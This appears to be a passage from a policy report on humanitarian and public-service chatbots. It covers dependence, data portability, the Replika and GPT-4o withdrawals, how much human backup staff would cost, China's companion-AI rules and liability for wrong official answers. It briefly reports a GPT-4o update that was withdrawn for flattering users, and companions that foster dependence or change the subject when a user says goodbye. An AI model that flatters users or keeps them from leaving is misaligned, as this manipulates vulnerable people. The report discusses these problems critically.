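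The dependence may then shift to the staff. Nava recommends the tool particularly for newer caseworkers, and someone who has used a chatbot to look up every rule since her first day may never have learned the rules. An organisation could check whether caseworkers know the rules by having them answer a few practice questions without the chatbot every few months.

### Moving to another provider

Suppose a man has spent six months discussing his residence permit with a charity's chatbot and wants to switch to a legal clinic. He'll need his case number, his deadlines, a list of the documents he has submitted and a note of what anyone promised him. A download of 400 messages contains these details, but a lawyer with twenty minutes won't have time to find them. A one-page summary would be more useful, as long as he can correct it first. Otherwise the next provider could take the chatbot's misunderstanding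 as fact.

The law gives users only limited help in moving their data to another service. Under the EU's GDPR, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. They can also demand the data they provided in a form that another organisation's software can read, but only if the first organisation handles it on the basis of consent or a contract. An aid organisation that follows the Red Cross handbook and relies on its humanitarian mandate instead has no duty to provide such a file, though it can still choose to. Relying on the mandate avoids a doubtful form of consent but removes a right that would have helped the user leave.

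The operator shouldn't automatically send all users their files, because someone else may search a user's phone. Some users will want the file on paper, and others will prefer the operator to send it straight to their new caseworker.

### When the company changes or withdraws the AI

Companion apps provide the best records of what people go through when a chatbot changes. On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, because of reports that minors could see sexual content. The company then removed erotic role play for users worldwide without warning. Companions had flirted back the day before, but now they replied with "let's change the subject".

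De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in the weeks before and after an update removed a feature from the app. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Posting increased overall, so the share of negative posts is more informative. By these figures, it rose from about a quarter to nearly two fifths. The researchers found no such shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

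*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a Harvard working paper in which the share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after Replika's update. If the shares refer to the same set of posts, that is an increase from about 4 posts to about 63. The increase is large and its timing suggests the update caused it, but the posts don't show how many Replika users were in distress, because users who weren't upset had less reason to post.

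Users reacted similarly when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, although it was a general model rather than a companion. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, but restored it for paying subscribers within days. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. If ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, that would be 100,000 people.

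In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it, for example for creative work. One person had named their companion Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". A copy of the chat history would not have given this person a way out, because they valued the model itself, which only OpenAI had.

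The #Keep4o protest lasted for months. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts made under the hashtag by 6,270 accounts up to March 2026, and used a language model to sort them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship and 28% said nothing else was equivalent. Only 2.3% of all interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives. Wu interprets this as doubt that the model could be replaced at all. But the hashtag attracted people who wanted the model back, and those who had found a replacement they liked were unlikely to keep posting under it.

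OpenAI also had reasons to want people to stop using GPT-4o. It had withdrawn one update of the model in April 2025 because the update flattered users, and it later listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. Some of what people missed may have been the flattery. The strength of the protest is therefore much better evidence that OpenAI shouldn't have removed the model overnight than that it should have kept it. One user wrote that they wished they had been able to say goodbye, which OpenAI could easily have allowed.

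### How far aid recipients resemble companion users

A companion user loses a relationship, while the woman in Mexico wants the chatbot for its list of shelters. If the operator replaced the model, she probably wouldn't notice. Her risk is that the new model makes different mistakes, or that the service is gone when she needs it. The people in the Replika studies were also unusual. Those who answered a survey on Reddit felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, and many were paying for it.

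The resemblance is much stronger for services that offer emotional support. The month-long trials found that a friendly manner increases attachment. A refugee who talks to a kind chatbot every night may come to feel about it much as Replika's users did, whatever the operator calls it. She may also have fewer people to turn to when the service ends.

Aid recipients have less power to object to losing an AI service than GPT-4o's users had. Those users complained in public, many of them were customers, and they got the model back within days. Sixty people who lose a chatbot in a refugee camp have no subscriptions to cancel and no public campaign to join. An operator that closes a service there may receive no complaints and conclude that nobody minded.

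### If the model supplier withdraws

An organisation can become dependent on AI too. Suppose a charity gets 40,000 questions a month. Its chatbot answers 32,000 of them, and ten caseworkers answer the other 8,000, or 800 each. If the model supplier withdraws, the charity would need 50 caseworkers to answer every question at that rate, so it would have to find 40 more.

In general, if the chatbot answers a share a of the questions, the charity needs

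1 / (1 − a)

times its present staff to replace it. At a = 0.5 that is twice the staff, at 0.8 it is five times, and at 0.9 ten times. This assumes that the charity has kept only the caseworkers it needs for the remaining questions. Going from 80% to 90% looks like modest progress in an annual report, but it doubles the factor by which the staff would have to grow in an emergency.

Suppose the charity starts hiring when it hears of the withdrawal and adds ten trained caseworkers at the end of each month. If the chatbot stops at once, 32,000 questions go unanswered in the first month, 24,000 in the second, 16,000 in the third and 8,000 in the fourth.

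| Notice from the supplier | Questions that go unanswered |
|---|---|
| None | 80,000 |
| Two weeks | 64,000 |
| Two months | 24,000 |
| Four months | 0 |

ChatGPT's users got roughly two weeks' notice that GPT-4o would be retired. OpenAI made no immediate change for organisations that rent models through its programming interface, although Wu notes that one version of GPT-4o disappeared from the interface four days after the retirement. An operator should therefore write a notice period into its contract, based on how fast it can hire.

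With a second supplier, a charity could restore its service in days instead of months, provided staff have already tested the second model on the charity's difficult questions and read the answers. The charity also needs its own copy of its articles, instructions, corrections and open cases, in a format that other software can read. If the only copy is on the first supplier's platform, the charity may be unable to switch even if it has signed a second contract.

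Neither measure helps if the charity runs out of money, or if a regulator stops the service, as the Italian authority did with Replika. Then only people can answer the questions, but they don't all have to be available on the first day. If a tenth of the chatbot's questions are urgent, such as those about a threat of violence or a deadline the next day, four extra caseworkers can answer those 3,200 questions a month. Until the chatbot stops, these four could do other work, as long as they take enough real cases to stay in practice.

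The other 28,800 people need something that works without the chat, such as a recorded telephone message, a radio announcement or a printed list at the clinic. This has to exist before the closure, because afterwards the charity can't use the chat to tell people where to go instead.

### What a reserve costs

Keeping forty caseworkers in reserve would defeat the purpose of the chatbot. At an assumed 40,000 dollars each, they would cost 1.6 million dollars a year, or about 4.17 dollars for every question the chatbot answers. Nava's team points out that caseworkers are expensive to train and hard to keep, and aid budgets have been falling fast. Paying people to wait for a disaster doesn't help anybody today. If the realistic choice is between a fragile chatbot and no service, most people who need an address tonight would rightly choose the chatbot.

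The objection is much weaker against a small reserve. Four caseworkers cost 160,000 dollars, or about 42 cents a question. An operator that leaves this out of the price of the service overstates its savings. An operator that can't afford it could limit the chatbot to questions where a sudden stop would do little harm, like opening hours, and leave questions about deadlines and shelter to its staff. Funders share the responsibility, because a funder that pays for the chatbot but refuses to pay for the reserve is choosing a more fragile service for users who weren't consulted.

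### China's rules on leaving and dependence

China has gone further than most countries in regulating how people leave a chatbot. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must offer an easy way out, such as a button or a keyword, and stop promptly when a user asks. They may not obstruct the user's exit by carrying on the conversation. A companion that responded to a goodbye by raising another topic would probably break this rule.

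Providers must also let people copy and delete their chat history. A provider that shuts down must give advance notice where it can, though the summary includes no minimum period. Two weeks' notice might satisfy the rule but still be far too short for our charity.

The rules forbid providers from inducing dependence or damaging people's real relationships. When somebody shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind them that they're talking to an AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, tell them how long they've been using it. A person who opens the app for ten minutes twelve times a day also spends two hours on it but would never trigger the two-hour notice.

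Providers have to monitor users to notice signs of dependence. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), an earlier draft of the rules would have required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence while protecting their privacy. This is hard to do because a manipulative operator could exploit a record of who is lonely and dependent. The final rules also require providers to contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life is in danger. This could save someone, but it could also put a woman in greater danger if her emergency contact is the man she fears.

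These rules exclude customer service and question-and-answer tools, so they wouldn't apply to most AI support services. They cover a chatbot that listens to lonely people, for example, but not a shelter finder. Fines reach about 30,000 dollars when a violation harms someone's life or health, which is little money for a large company, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

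### Who pays for a wrong official answer

In Britain, the loss from a wrong official answer mostly falls on the person who relied on it. According to the consumer organisation Which?, someone who acts on a wrong tax answer from GOV.UK Chat still owes the tax and may also have to pay a penalty. The tax authority, HMRC, may be bound by its own wrong advice only if relying on that advice was reasonable and enforcing the law would be so unfair that it was an abuse of power. Which? thinks this defence is unlikely to work because users see repeated reminders to check the chatbot's answers.

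The warnings therefore help the government more than the user, because they can determine who bears the loss when an answer is wrong but may not change what people do with it.

Users may also be unable to prove what the app told them. According to Which?, the app saves a user's conversations for 90 days and the government keeps its logs for 12 months. A landlord who asks in May 2026 about that year's rent has until January 2028 to file the tax return. By then both copies will be gone, and she will have no record of the answer unless she took a screenshot.

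Benefits claimants face a similar rule, which predates chatbots. The Upper Tribunal's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v IL (ESA)* (2025) confirms that the government can recover an overpayment of universal credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, whatever caused it, including the government's own mistakes. A claimant can appeal only against the size of the debt. According to CPAG, a child poverty charity, the only way to challenge the decision to recover it is judicial review, a procedure in the higher courts that few people on benefits could manage alone.

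One woman did succeed in challenging a demand for repayment. In *Overpayments*, Williams describes how K, as the court called her, repeatedly asked the Department for Work and Pensions whether it was right to pay her for her 17-year-old son, who was doing an apprenticeship. Staff told her it was, but the department later demanded £8,623.20 back. The High Court ruled the demand unlawful in February 2023. The Public Law Project (2023), the legal charity that represented K, says repayment would have left her without enough to live on.

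K's case did not involve AI, and a chatbot user would probably have a weaker one. K had given the department her details and kept asking people who had access to them. GOV.UK Chat can't open a user's file, and it gives general answers that it tells users to check. If a user relies on it once and never calls, a court may well find that she should have called.

People who never claim a benefit are in an even worse position. If a chatbot wrongly tells a mother that she isn't entitled to one, she has no debt to dispute and no decision to appeal, and she may never learn that she lost anything. Amnesty's main worry about GOV.UK Chat is that it could put people off asking for social security.

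The government could take on some of this risk at a modest cost. If the user wants, it could keep each conversation until the deadline for disputing the matter has passed. It could also cancel penalties and debts caused by official error for anyone who followed a clear answer in good faith. The user would still owe the tax, as they would have if the answer had been right. But each wrong answer would cost the government money, which would give it a reason to find the mistake before the next person asks.
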